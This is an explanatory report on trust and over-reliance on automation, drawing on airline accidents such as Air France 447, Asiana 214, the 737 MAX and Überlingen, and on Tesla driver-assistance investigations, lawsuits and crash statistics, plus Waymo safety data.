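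Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, make the more basic objection that calibration requires a known right answer. They imagine a hiker at a foggy fork in the trail as a thunderstorm approaches. An AI tool correctly identifies the left path as shorter. The hiker takes it, finds no shelter from the rain, slips and suffers a head injury. By the usual measures, the hiker relied appropriately on correct advice. But the hiker's real problem was deciding whether speed mattered most, and whether to wait, turn back or ask someone with more experience. Benk and Sokol accept that calibration is useful when the problem is well defined.

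A researcher could score the advice on shelter as well as distance, but whoever decides what belongs in the score also determines who counts as over-reliant. This is a small problem for an autopilot that is supposed to hold a selected altitude, because anyone can check whether it did. It is a bigger problem for a navigation app, whose fastest route may be a bad choice for a nervous driver at night. It is hardest to solve for music recommendation, because there is no correct next song to score a suggestion against.

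### What nobody has measured in everyday apps

There seem to be no published over-reliance or under-reliance rates for navigation apps or music services in ordinary use. To calculate these rates for a navigation app, researchers would need to know which route it recommended, which route the driver took and how long the alternative would have taken. The company can log the first two and could estimate the third from other vehicles on that road, but it would not know whether a driver left the route out of distrust or to buy petrol. A music service can record which songs a listener skipped, but not which songs the listener would have preferred among those it never played.

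Researchers would also have to follow the same users for years, and *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk* notes that few studies track calibration over time. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (2024) proposes that organisations test whether their staff notice mistakes in AI advice, much as they hold fire drills. An office can do this safely if a supervisor is ready to correct the mistake, but a navigation company can't send drivers down dangerous roads to see who refuses.

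Much of the evidence from real use therefore comes from accident reports. These record cases where people relied too much on a system and it ended badly. They rarely record cases where someone checked the system in time, and almost never cases where someone switched off a system that would have done better than they did.

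## When has reliance on the autopilot caused accidents, and when has it prevented them?

Airline flying became much safer during the decades when cockpits became more automated. Airbus's yearly review, *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents* (2026), sorts Western-built jets into four generations by their equipment.

| Generation | In service from | New equipment | Fatal accidents per million flights (latest ten-year average) |
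|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1952 | Dials and gauges, early autopilots | 2.45 |
| 2 | 1964 | Better autopilots and automatic throttles | 1.11 |
| 3 | 1980 | Screens, flight management computers, terrain warnings | 0.14 |
| 4 | 1988 | Computers that limit what the pilot can command | 0.04 |

The fall from 2.45 to 0.04 doesn't prove that automation was the cause, because the figures come from different times. The first-generation average ends around 1981, while the fourth-generation average covers 2016 to 2025. Airbus credits regulation, training and safety culture as well as technology. It also has an interest in the result, since its aircraft made 79% of fourth-generation flights in 2025.

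Even over the same ten years, fourth-generation aircraft had less than a third as many fatal accidents per flight as third-generation aircraft, but they may also belong to better-run airlines. According to IATA (2026), the airlines' trade association, airlines on the registry of its safety audit had 0.98 accidents per million flights in 2025, while the others had 2.55. Those figures include non-fatal accidents, so the comparison is loose, but the choice of airline seems to matter almost as much as the generation of aircraft. The fourth generation's rate of 0.04 also represents fewer than ten accidents in ten years, so two more crashes would raise it noticeably.

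The types of accident that declined are better evidence. Fourth-generation computers stop a pilot from raising the nose too far, and the rate of fatal accidents from loss of control is 91% lower in that generation than in the third. Runway overruns and veer-offs fell less, by 60%. Third-generation aircraft introduced terrain warnings, and their rate of controlled flight into terrain, in which a crew flies a working aircraft into the ground, is 87% lower than the second generation's. These averages go back to 1958, so they also combine different eras. Still, if better training were the only cause, it is not obvious why the accidents that the new equipment was built to prevent would have fallen more than others.

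Systems that warn or limit the pilot are separate from the autopilot. Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* (2026) reports that the fatal accident rate fell by 60% between 2006–2015 and 2016–2025, long after autopilots had become standard. The statistics therefore support warnings and protections more clearly than they support the autopilot.

Boeing lists 36 jet accidents in 2025, and only one description mentions the autopilot. In that accident, a United Airlines 787 changed altitude after its autopilot disconnected in cruise, and one person was seriously injured. The descriptions are only a sentence or two long, so automation could have played a role in the others without being mentioned. Both manufacturers also leave out the Air India crash of June 2025, which killed 260 people, because investigators had not determined its cause.

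### Air France 447: a sudden handover

On the night of 31 May 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 left Rio de Janeiro for Paris with 228 people on board. A few hours later it was cruising at 35,000 feet over the Atlantic, with the captain resting and two copilots at the controls. The French accident investigation agency, the BEA, reconstructed the rest of the flight in its 2012 final report.

- **2:10:05.** Ice crystals had probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The autopilot disconnected, followed by the automatic throttle. On the left-hand display, the speed dropped from about 275 knots to 60. One copilot took the controls and pulled the nose up.
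- **2:10:51.** The aircraft had climbed above 37,000 feet and was losing speed. The stall warning began and sounded continuously for 54 seconds. The pilot flying selected full thrust and kept pulling the nose up.
- **About 2:11:42.** The captain came back. Within seconds the stall warning stopped, although the aircraft was falling at about 10,000 feet a minute.
- **About 2:12:17.** The pilot flying lowered the nose, and the stall warning started again.
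- **2:14:28.** The aircraft hit the sea, and everyone on board died.

A wing stalls when it meets the air at too steep an angle and loses lift, and the pilot recovers by lowering the nose. The A330's computers discarded the measured angle whenever the measured speed was below 60 knots, which silenced the stall warning in the deepest part of the stall. When the pilot correctly lowered the nose, the speed and angle readings became valid and the warning came back.

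The original fault made the left-hand speed display wrong for only 29 seconds and the right-hand one for at most 61. Airlines had a procedure for unreliable airspeed, which centred on controlling the aircraft's pitch and thrust, but neither copilot called for it. Neither had practised the procedure, or flying by hand, at high altitude.

The BEA thinks the pilot flying may have feared that the aircraft was going too fast, since he reduced thrust at one point and later tried to extend the speedbrakes. He may also have shared a common belief that this aircraft could not stall. In normal operation the computers do prevent a stall, but they had lost that protection along with the speed readings. His colleague had read out the change, but the pilot flying may not have understood what it meant.

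He probably also trusted the flight director, a pair of bars on the display that show a pilot where to point the nose. The bars had disappeared and then come back in a mode that commanded a climb of 1,400 feet a minute. The procedure recommended switching them off. The investigators wrote only that the flight director likely had an influence and that the pilot could have been tempted to follow it, which is less definite than the headline of AIN's *Final AF447 Report Suggests Pilot Slavishly Followed Flight Director Pitch-Up Commands* (2012).

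If that is right, the pilot trusted an automated display too much and the stall warning too little. The warning was correct every time it sounded, but it had sounded briefly twice just after the autopilot disconnected, and the BEA suggests that this made the crew doubt it. Another alarm had been sounding for 34 of the 46 seconds before the continuous stall warning began, so the crew may not have recognised the new sound. A general lesson to trust automation less would not have helped them much, because they needed to ignore the bars and obey the warning.

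### Asiana 214: a mode that no one noticed

Mode confusion occurs when a person thinks an automated system is in one mode but it is in another. It contributed to the crash of an Asiana Airlines Boeing 777 at San Francisco on 6 July 2013, in clear weather with 307 people on board. The NTSB's *Crash of Asiana Airlines Flight 214* describes the sequence of events.

The aircraft was too high as it approached the runway. To descend faster, the pilot flying selected an autopilot mode called flight level change. This mode flies towards the altitude the crew has set, which was above the aircraft, so the aircraft began to climb. The pilot disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle. That put the automatic throttle into a mode called HOLD, in which it does not control speed. None of the three pilots in the cockpit noticed the change.

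At 500 feet above the airport, the aircraft was flying at the correct speed of 137 knots, so a glance at the speed would not have revealed a problem. But the speed was falling rapidly and the engines were at idle. The aircraft was also descending at about 1,200 feet a minute instead of the required 700 or so, a rate at which it would reach the ground in 25 seconds. Either problem was reason to abandon the approach. The crew recognised the problem at about 200 feet but did not try to climb away until below 100 feet, when the aircraft could no longer do so. The tail struck a seawall and three passengers died.

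The pilots seem to have believed that the automatic throttle was controlling their speed. That belief was reasonable in general, but wrong in HOLD mode, where the 777's throttle doesn't activate as it normally would if the speed gets too low. Lee and See's idea of specificity applies here, since the pilots needed to trust the throttle in some modes and not in others. The NTSB found that Boeing's documentation and Asiana's training had described the system inadequately, which made this kind of error more likely.

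It also found that the crew had monitored the airspeed poorly. Better documentation would not have excused this, because the pilots could see the airspeed on their display whatever they believed about the throttle.

Smaller versions of this error are common enough in light aircraft to have a name, "automation surprises". In *Automation Surprises*, Trescott (2026) explains how a pilot can cause one by activating a landing procedure or setting the next altitude too early. He advises pilots to learn both how to make the right selection and how to undo a wrong one.

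### The 737 MAX: a function that pilots did not know about

Boeing gave the 737 MAX larger engines, mounted further forward than on earlier 737s. These engines tended to push the nose up when the wings met the air at a steep angle. To make the aircraft handle like its predecessors, Boeing added software called MCAS, which turned the horizontal tail to push the nose down. MCAS acted only when a pilot was flying by hand with the flaps up. It relied on a single sensor on the side of the nose and could activate repeatedly.

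Boeing left MCAS out of the pilots' manual, with the FAA's agreement. When a Lion Air 737 MAX took off from Jakarta on 29 October 2018, its sensor was reading about 21 degrees too high. The crew got a false stall warning and conflicting speed and altitude readings. After they raised the flaps, MCAS began to push the nose down. The captain used the switches on his control column to raise it again more than 20 times. He then handed over to the first officer, who corrected the trim less, and the aircraft dived into the Java Sea. All 189 people on board died.

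Boeing had assumed that a crew would treat such movements as a runaway stabiliser, a known fault that pilots stop by switching off the electric motor that moves the tail. The crew flying the same aircraft the day before had done this, with help from a third pilot in the cockpit. But pilots usually learned to recognise a runaway as continuous movement, and MCAS stopped and started. Boeing had not tested how pilots would react to MCAS together with the alarms that a faulty sensor also sets off. Indonesia's investigators listed the missing information in manuals and training among the causes, along with the design and errors in maintenance and crew coordination.

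The pilots had never heard of this function, so they could neither trust nor distrust it. They were flying by hand, and the captain fought the software for several minutes. More suspicion of the autopilot would not have told him what was moving the tail, so it would be wrong to call this excessive trust in automation.

The second crash is less clear-cut. By the time an Ethiopian Airlines MAX took off from Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019, Boeing and the FAA had sent airlines instructions for switching off the motor. The crew switched it off after a sensor failed, but the engines were still at take-off thrust, and the plane was flying too fast for the pilots to turn the tail back by hand. They switched the motor on again, and MCAS pushed the nose down once more. The crash killed 157 people.

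Ethiopian investigators blamed MCAS. American and French investigators agreed that it started the accident but thought the Ethiopian report should have said more about how the crew handled speed and thrust. Even if they are right, the crew's mistake was in managing an emergency, not in expecting too much of the software.

The people who trusted too much were outside the cockpit. Airlines and pilots had relied on the regulator, which had relied on Boeing. In 2021 Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA group that decides what training pilots need, and it agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion. Regulators grounded the MAX for 20 months in the United States and longer elsewhere. The new version of MCAS compares two sensors, acts only once each time the angle of attack becomes too high, and can always be overcome by a pilot pulling back on the control column.

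In Boeing's table, the MAX's rate of fatal crashes that destroyed the aircraft is 0.27 per million departures, compared with 0.04 for its main rival, the Airbus A320neo family. Both MAX crashes happened in the plane's first two years of service.

### Überlingen: one crew obeyed the warning and the other did not

Airliners carry a collision-avoidance system called TCAS, which exchanges radio signals with nearby aircraft. If two aircraft are about to collide, their systems coordinate so that one crew hears an order to climb and the other an order to descend.

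On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev Tu-154 and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft were approaching each other at 36,000 feet near Überlingen in southern Germany. One controller in Zurich was handling the traffic at two workstations while a colleague rested. Maintenance had disabled his main telephone line and part of the equipment that would have alerted him to the conflict. He noticed it 43 seconds before the collision and told the Tupolev to descend.

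Seven seconds later, TCAS told the Tupolev to climb and the 757 to descend. A copilot on the Tupolev pointed out that the system was telling them to climb, but the crew kept following the controller, who repeated his instruction. The 757's crew followed TCAS. Both aircraft descended and collided, killing all 71 people on board, including 52 children.

Either source of advice would have worked if both crews had acted on the same one.

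| | 757 follows TCAS and descends | 757 stays level |
|---|---|---|
| **Tupolev follows TCAS and climbs** | They pass clear | They probably pass clear |
| **Tupolev follows the controller and descends** | They collide | They probably pass clear |

This was under-reliance, because the Tupolev's crew rejected a system that was right. But the airline's manuals treated the controller's instructions as the most important protection and TCAS as an additional aid. German investigators found that the international rules were incomplete and partly contradictory. In a near miss over Japan in 2001, the crew of one of the two airliners had also obeyed a controller instead of TCAS.

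International rules now require pilots to follow TCAS even if a controller says the opposite. Pilots can decide how far to rely on most other automation without affecting anyone else's choice, but a crew that follows TCAS may be worse off if the other crew does not, so the rule has to be the same for everyone.

Obeying a TCAS order carries a small risk of injury. Two of the accidents on Boeing's list for 2025 happened when airliners in cruise responded to an order, and each left one person seriously injured. TCAS does not order climbs or descents when an aircraft is close to the ground, so it could not command an escape before a regional jet and a US Army helicopter collided near Washington in January 2025, killing 67 people.

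### When satellite interference causes false warnings

A terrain warning system compares the aircraft's position with a stored map of the ground and calls "pull up" if the aircraft is about to hit something. The position normally comes from satellite signals. Jamming drowns out these signals, while spoofing replaces them with false ones. If a spoofed receiver places an aircraft over mountains when it is over the sea, the crew can get an urgent warning in safe flight. The false warning can also come hours after the interference has ended.

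According to IATA, airlines reported 67% more jamming and 193% more spoofing in 2025 than in 2023. Some of this increase may reflect better reporting, since the number of flights grew far less. The figures don't show how many false terrain warnings resulted.

Crews may learn to ignore terrain warnings if too many are false. Suppose crews get 10 true warnings and 10 false ones in a year, and interference then adds 180 false ones. The chance that a given warning is true drops from 50% to 5%. But if an unnecessary climb costs $5,000 and a crash costs $500 million, the crew should still climb whenever the warning has more than a 1 in 100,000 chance of being true. In this example, a crew could reasonably obey a warning it believes is probably false.

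Few people behave this way after dozens of false alarms, and an abrupt climb in crowded airspace can also be dangerous. Some airlines therefore let crews switch off the map-based warnings at high altitude in affected regions. This prevents false alarms where there is no ground to hit, but the crew has to remember to switch the warnings back on before descending. A simpler set of warnings still works without satellites because it uses a radio altimeter, which measures height above the ground directly.

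Losing the signal completely can be dangerous too. *When GPS Fails* (Godlewski, 2026) describes the fatal crash of an air ambulance in New Mexico, which lost GPS to military jamming over mountains on a dark night. The NTSB's report was still preliminary, so the jamming's role in the crash was not settled. Godlewski advises pilots who lose reliable GPS during an approach at night or in cloud to climb immediately and then work out where they are.

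### Systems that take over from the pilot

In most accidents that automation prevents, nothing happens, and nobody records a save. The clearest exceptions are systems that act when a pilot can't.

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto-GCAS, compares a fighter jet's predicted path with a terrain map and warns the pilot if the jet is about to hit the ground. If the pilot doesn't respond, the system rolls the wings level, pulls up and then returns control. The US Air Force introduced it on the F-16 in 2014 and credits it with saving more than ten pilots. In 2016 a student pilot over Arizona lost consciousness in a hard turn, and his jet dived towards the ground until the system recovered it.

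These saves are unusually good evidence because there is little doubt that a jet diving at the ground with an unconscious pilot would otherwise have crashed. Auto-GCAS waits until almost the last moment at which it can still avoid the ground, because its designers did not want to annoy pilots, who would distrust a system that interfered with deliberate low flying.

Some light aircraft have an emergency system that can land the plane if the pilot falls ill. Garmin's Autoland, which the FAA first approved in 2020, starts when a passenger presses a button or the system detects that the pilot may be incapacitated. It chooses an airport based on weather, fuel and runway length. It then announces its plans over the radio, lands and stops the engines.

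Autoland's first known use in a real emergency came on 20 December 2025, when a twin-engined King Air carrying two pilots and no passengers lost cabin pressure after leaving Aspen, Colorado. The system switched on automatically and landed the aircraft safely near Denver. The operator later said that the pilots had stayed conscious and had chosen to let the system continue because they were flying in icing conditions over mountains and didn't know why the pressure had failed. The pilots might well have landed safely themselves, so this landing is weaker evidence of a life saved than the Arizona recovery.

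### Light aircraft and the November 2026 warning

On 16 November 2026 the General Aviation Joint Safety Committee, a US government and industry group for the safety of private and small commercial aircraft, warned pilots about relying too heavily on automation. *GA Safety Group Highlights Automation Risks in CFIT Accidents* (Walsh, 2026) reports the committee's estimate that a pilot flies a working aircraft of this kind into terrain or an obstacle about 40 times a year. About half of these accidents are fatal.

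The committee gave several ways in which an autopilot can contribute to accidents. Some autopilots in light aircraft can't relate the aircraft's position to the terrain, so they will hold a selected altitude into a hillside. An autopilot can also hide a developing fault, such as ice on the wings, a fuel imbalance or a faulty sensor, so the pilot may not notice how badly the aircraft is flying until the autopilot disconnects. *Cockpit Automation*, from the online aviation safety library SKYbrary, adds that automation can put an aircraft into a state from which ordinary hand flying may not recover it.

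FAA Safety Briefing (2022), the regulator's magazine for private pilots, had already reported the committee's view that over-reliance on automation can precede many of these accidents. Both publications also credit electronic warnings and better displays with reducing the number of such accidents.

Neither gives a count of accidents in which automation played a part, and even a count would not be enough without the hours flown with the autopilot on and off. If the autopilot was on in 10 of a year's 40 accidents and for half of all flying hours, the accident rate with it on would be a third of the rate with it off. If it was on for only a tenth of those hours, the accident rate with it on would be three times the rate with it off. The committee's examples show that an autopilot can contribute to an accident, but not whether pilots who use one crash more often.

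The figures for other causes are firmer. In 11 of the 41 accidents a committee studied, pilots navigating by sight had continued into cloud or poor visibility. All 11 accidents were fatal, although six of the pilots were qualified to fly by instruments. More than 75% of such accidents happen in daylight, and more than half of those happen in good visibility. Hitting wires is another common cause. These accidents often happen below 200 feet, and an autopilot is seldom a likely explanation for them. The committee's advice to practise flying by hand is still sensible.

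### Is "over-reliance" a finding or a label?

The word "reliance" appears more often in comments on accidents than in official lists of causes. Military Aerospace's *NTSB* (2014) reports that after the Asiana investigation, the NTSB's acting chairman, Christopher Hart, said the crew had "over-relied on automated systems without fully understanding how they interacted". The probable cause cites poor management of the descent, the accidental loss of automatic speed control, inadequate monitoring and a late decision to climb away, but does not include Hart's phrase. The NTSB lists "automation reliance" with expectation, workload and fatigue as reasons for the inadequate monitoring, without saying how much each contributed.

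Flight recorders can show that the speed was falling and that nobody responded for many seconds, but not why. The recording would look the same whether the pilot was tired, busy or too trusting of the automatic throttle. Evidence about the pilot's habits and instructions can support the last explanation, and investigators had some in this case. NTSB's *Operational Factors* reports that Asiana's policy was to use automation as much as possible, and that its crews usually left the autopilot on down to 1,000 feet. But that also means the pilots relied on automation because their employer wanted them to.

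The BEA compared the Air France 447 crew with earlier crews who had lost airspeed readings and survived. Those crews had also often doubted the stall warning and had repeatedly failed to use the official procedure. The Air France crew's first reactions were therefore not unusual, though the sharp climb that followed was disastrous. The BEA blamed training, the lack of a clear display of the speed fault, and the industry's failure to learn from the earlier cases. It did not list over-reliance as a cause.

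As Alberdi et al. warned, the wrong label can lead to the wrong remedy. If the Asiana crew trusted the automatic throttle too much in general, airlines should teach pilots to be more sceptical of it. If the pilots had a false belief about one mode, it would be better to explain or redesign that mode. The evidence for the false belief is stronger, since the aircraft's documentation described the mode poorly. But the evidence also supports a narrower charge of complacency, because checking the airspeed takes only a second and a crew on final approach has to do it whatever they believe about the throttle.

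Whether reliance is labeled excessive also depends on how the flight ends. The King Air's two pilots were awake and able to fly, but they let a computer that had never landed an aircraft in a real emergency choose the airport and land the plane. If the plane had run off the runway, investigators would have had to ask whether the pilots had relied on the computer too much, even though their decision would have been the same.

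## What happens when drivers supervise a car that steers itself?

Driver assistance puts ordinary drivers in much the same position as airline pilots in cruise, watching a system and ready to take over if something goes wrong. Customers of a driverless taxi service, such as the one Waymo runs in several American cities, have nothing to supervise, like passengers on an airliner.

Engineers rate driving automation on a scale from 0 (none) to 5 (fully self-driving). Tesla Autopilot and Tesla's more capable system, Full Self-Driving (Supervised), are both at Level 2. At this level, the system continuously assists with steering and speed, but the driver is fully responsible for driving, according to NTSB's *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026). Condon (2026) reports in *Runaway Tesla that crashed into a grandmother’s living room* that Tesla added the word "Supervised" after regulators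 and car experts complained that the original name was misleading.

A driver has far less time to take over than a pilot in cruise. The crew of Air France 447 had more than four minutes between losing the autopilot and hitting the sea. At 70 mph, a car reaches a stopped lorry 156 metres ahead in five seconds. A driver who is watching when the lorry comes into view can react in a second and a half, brake hard on a dry road and stop with nearly 40 metres to spare. A driver who looks up two seconds late hits the lorry at about 40 mph. Airline pilots practise emergencies in simulators, but a motorist can buy a Level 2 car and use the system the same day.

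Drivers can't rely on a warning either. In March 2026 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, stepped up an investigation covering 3.2 million cars into how Full Self-Driving performs in fog and other poor visibility. In the crashes it reviewed, NHTSA (2026) found that the system had not detected that its cameras were impaired, or had alerted the driver only immediately before impact. Bainbridge advised that automatic systems should fail obviously, which matters more when the supervisor has five seconds to respond.

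### The investigation of Tesla Autopilot

NHTSA's largest investigation of driver assistance concerned Tesla Autopilot and began after Teslas crashed into emergency scenes. NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024) covers 956 crashes reported up to August 2023. The agency set aside 489 of them, for example because another vehicle was at fault, Autopilot was not in use or there was too little data. It sorted the other 467 into three groups.

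- In 211 crashes, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle, person or object in its path. Thirteen of these crashes were fatal, and 14 people died.
- In 145, the car lost its grip on a wet or otherwise slippery road.
- In 111, the driver had apparently switched off the automatic steering by accident, and the car left the road.

NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) covers 109 frontal crashes for which investigators could determine how long an attentive driver could have seen the hazard. The hazard would have been visible for at least five seconds in 59 of these crashes, including 19 in which it would have been visible for at least ten. It would have been visible for less than two seconds in only eight. In 82% of the 135 incidents where investigators could establish how the driver responded, the driver braked less than a second before the crash or not at all.

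NHTSA studied only crashes, which leaves out every driver who took over in time. People who hit something while driving unaided often haven't braked either. The figures therefore show that many of the drivers using Tesla Autopilot weren't watching, but not whether Autopilot makes crashes more common. They also show that the car's attention checks were inadequate, because drivers satisfied them and still crashed.

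The accidental switch-offs resemble the Asiana crash at San Francisco. When a driver turned the wheel hard enough, the automatic steering switched off but the cruise control stayed on, so the car kept its speed as it drifted out of its lane. Of the 55 such crashes that NHTSA examined in detail, 43 happened less than five seconds after the automatic steering switched off.

NHTSA also compared Tesla Autopilot with other makers' systems and called Tesla an outlier. When a driver adjusted the steering, Autopilot resisted and then switched off, which can discourage people from steering at all. The other systems allowed the adjustment and then resumed by themselves. The agency also criticised the name "Autopilot", since other makers use words such as "assist" or "team".

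*Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* gives some support to the point about steering. For this study, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that US insurers fund, surveyed 1,260 owners who regularly use driver assistance. Those whose systems allow manual steering were 40% to 48% less likely to say they would keep their hands off the wheel in situations that make most drivers nervous. But the owners had chosen their cars and were describing what they would do, so the difference may not come from the steering design.

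In December 2023 Tesla recalled all 2,031,220 US cars with Autopilot. It accepted that the controls might not be enough to prevent misuse, and sent out a software update with more effective warnings and changes to reduce confusion between modes. NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) shows that 98.8% of the cars had received the update by the end of 2025.

That figure doesn't show whether the remedy works. NHTSA opened a review of that question in April 2024, after 20 further crashes and some worrying preliminary tests (*Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness*, 2024). Part of the remedy worked only if the owner opted in, and a driver could easily reverse it. NHTSA does not seem to have published a result so far.

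### How drivers change over a month

IIHS and the AgeLab at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology lent people cars with driver assistance and recorded what they did. IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* (2020), whose figures the researchers later corrected, describes ten people who drove a Volvo S90 for a month. By the end, they were more than 3 times as likely to show signs of disengagement as at the start, and 17 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel. These multiples are imprecise because they come from only ten drivers, and if drivers rarely took both hands off the wheel at the start, they may still have done so infrequently at the end.

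A later study followed 29 Volvo drivers for four weeks. According to IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024), they ate, groomed themselves or used electronics more often with the system on than when driving unaided. The system may not be the whole cause, because drivers may switch it on when the road is quiet and they would be more likely to do these things anyway. But this is a weaker explanation for why two of the three groups became more distracted in the second half of the month. The third group, which the researchers chose because its members drove a lot on highways, did not become more distracted, but its members were distracted more than 30% of the time from the beginning.

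The same institutions gave 14 people who had never used driver assistance a 2020 Tesla Model 3. At that time the car measured attention only by the force of the driver's hands on the wheel. If it detected no force for a while, it showed a reminder, then gave louder and more insistent alerts. If the driver still did nothing, the car slowed to a stop and disabled Tesla Autopilot for the rest of the trip.

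Over just over 12,000 miles, the drivers triggered 3,858 warnings, or about one every three miles. About half the time, they had at least one hand on the wheel but weren't moving it enough for the sensor to detect. They let only 72 warnings escalate. Sixteen ended in a lockout, and one driver had 12 of those.

The rate of first reminders rose by 26% between the first week and the fourth, while the rate of escalations fell by 64%. Drivers had learned how long they could ignore the road before they had to nudge the wheel. Around the time of each alert, they looked away from the road and took both hands off the wheel more often than before, so the fall in escalations did not mean they had become more attentive. Bainbridge likewise doubted that writing down readings keeps plant operators attentive, because they can do it without noticing what the readings are.

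### The Florida verdict

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Model S equipped with Tesla Autopilot in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone. Insurance Journal (2026) reports that he bent to look for it and drove through an intersection at about 62 mph. The car hit a parked SUV and the couple standing beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, suffered severe injuries.

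In August 2025, in *Benavides v. Tesla*, a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33% responsible for the crash and the driver 67%. Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) lists damages against Tesla of $19.5 million for Benavides' estate, $23.1 million for Angulo and $200 million as punishment.

Tesla blames McGee alone, according to *Tesla Argues It Deserves a New Florida Trial*. The company says he kept his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the safety features, and ignored repeated warnings about what the car could not do. It also says no car in 2019 could have braked automatically for objects outside its lane and off the road.

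The case against Tesla also concerned what the company had led drivers to expect. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* describes a 2016 commercial, which the judge discussed before the trial, in which Tesla told viewers that the person in the driver's seat was "only there for legal reasons" and that the car was driving itself. The footage later turned out to be staged.

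Tesla's point about the accelerator is a good explanation of why the car didn't brake, but a weaker answer to the claim that the company had encouraged drivers to look away. The jury's split is consistent with both the explanation and the claim. The verdict covers only one driver and one crash, so it is poor evidence of how many other drivers trust the system too much.

The judge upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed. In July several outside parties backed the company. The Washington Legal Foundation argues that there is no legal basis for punishing Tesla when the jury held the driver primarily responsible (*WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla*, 2026). Three states want the court to throw out the judgment or at least limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation, which would reduce the total from $243 million to about $170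 million (Electrek, *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*). The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) also filed a brief for Tesla that month and lists the appeal as pending.

Claims Journal's *Tesla Sued After Woman Killed by Car Crashing into Her House* (2026) reports more than a dozen lawsuits that blame Tesla's technology for fatal crashes. Few such cases end in a verdict. Tesla won two trials in California in 2023 and settled several other cases confidentially. Carscoops' *Tesla Settles Potentially Costly Lawsuit Over Autopilot Death* (2026) reports that Tesla settled another in September 2026.

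### The Texas house crash

On 19 June 2026 a Tesla Model 3 sped along a residential street in Katy, Texas, continued past the end of the road and crashed through the wall of a house. Martha Avila, who was 76, died. The driver told police he had passed out while using Autopilot, according to The Next Web's *The driver who crashed a Tesla into a Texas home*. Avila's family sued Tesla within days, arguing that its technology had failed to detect that the road had ended.

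The NTSB's preliminary findings, released on 15 July, are quite different. The system was Full Self-Driving (Supervised), not Tesla Autopilot, and the driver had overridden it by pressing the accelerator all the way down. The car was doing more than 70 mph in a 30 mph zone. Tesla had said much the same four days after the crash, when outsiders could not check it. Covering Katy reports that prosecutors charged the driver with manslaughter on 1 July.

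According to The Next Web's summary, the NTSB said the driver caused the crash, but the agency has not yet determined a probable cause. The data show that he pressed the pedal but not why, and a person who passes out could conceivably slump with a foot on it. Even so, the car's software did not set that speed, and anyone who counted the crash as a software failure based on the driver's first account would have been wrong.

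The same caution applies to larger collections of crashes. NHTSA reviewed 956 crashes initially linked to Tesla Autopilot and excluded 81 because the system was not fully engaged or had nothing to do with the crash. Drivers and Tesla have obvious motives to blame each other. Vehicle data can settle some of these disputes, but Tesla holds much of it.

### Does driver assistance prevent crashes?

Tesla reported one crash for every 6.36 million miles driven with Tesla Autopilot in use in the third quarter of 2025, and one for every 993,000 miles driven without it. Based on these figures, driving with the system appears 6.4 times as safe.

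People use driver assistance mostly on motorways, which are safer than other roads. *Convenience or safety system* (Cicchino, 2024) notes that interstates carried 26% of US miles in 2021 but had only 10% of crashes, so other roads had about 3.2 times as many crashes per mile. If drivers used a system with no safety benefit on interstates and nowhere else, it would appear to make driving 3.2 times as safe. Adjusting for this would reduce the advantage in Tesla's figures from 6.4 times to 2. Real drivers don't divide their miles so neatly, but a published adjustment by Noah Goodall, which Cicchino cites, also found that crash rates with and without Tesla Autopilot were closer than Tesla had reported.

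Tesla's crash counts are also incomplete, because the company mostly learns of crashes in which an airbag or similar device went off. NHTSA found that airbags deploy in only 18% of crashes reported to police, so an exactly average fleet would look more than five times as safe as average if someone compared its airbag crashes with everyone else's police-reported ones. Comparing Teslas with other Teslas avoids this mistake but not the one about roads. Both comparisons measure the system together with its driver, including every time the driver stepped in.

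Independent studies have found less benefit. Cicchino used police reports from 17 states to compare crash rates for Nissan Rogues and BMWs with different equipment. IIHS (2024) summarises the results for the Rogue, which are all relative to cars that had no crash-avoidance features.

| Equipment on the Nissan Rogue | Reduction in front-to-rear crashes |
|---|---|
| Collision warning and automatic emergency braking | 49% |
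| The same, plus adaptive cruise control | 54% |
| Driver assistance (ProPILOT Assist) | 62% |

The apparent benefit of automatic steering in the last row was probably due to something else about the cars or their owners. Cicchino found the same apparent benefit on roads with limits of 35 mph or less, where few people use driver assistance and the Rogue's steering works only behind another vehicle. Better headlights may be part of the explanation, since Rogues with ProPILOT Assist were more likely to have them and the differences were greatest in the dark. On the BMWs, for which Cicchino could study only lane departures, driver assistance made no significant difference.

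The systems may still have an effect. The researchers knew which cars had driver assistance but not whether it was on. If drivers used it for a tenth of their miles and it prevented a fifth of the crashes in those miles, their total crashes would fall by only 2%, which would be very hard to detect. The cars were also from 2013 to 2019, and newer systems may do better.

The same weakness means these studies can't rule out a small increase in crashes. Drivers do become less attentive, and the system may prevent about as many crashes as their inattention causes. The evidence for emergency braking is much stronger, and drivers don't have to monitor it because it acts only when a collision is close. A driver who switched it off out of distrust would give up a feature that roughly halves rear-end crashes.

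### Driverless taxis and public opinion

Nobody in a Waymo has to watch the road, so distracted supervision isn't a problem. Its safety record is also easier to interpret than Tesla's because nobody takes the wheel when traffic gets difficult. Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (2026) reports the company's analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026, in which Waymo's cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have had.

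That is a large difference over a long distance, although Waymo did the analysis and decides where its cars operate. The analysis is less informative about deaths, because human drivers would have had only about three over that distance at the US average of a little over one per 100 million miles, which is too few for a precise comparison.

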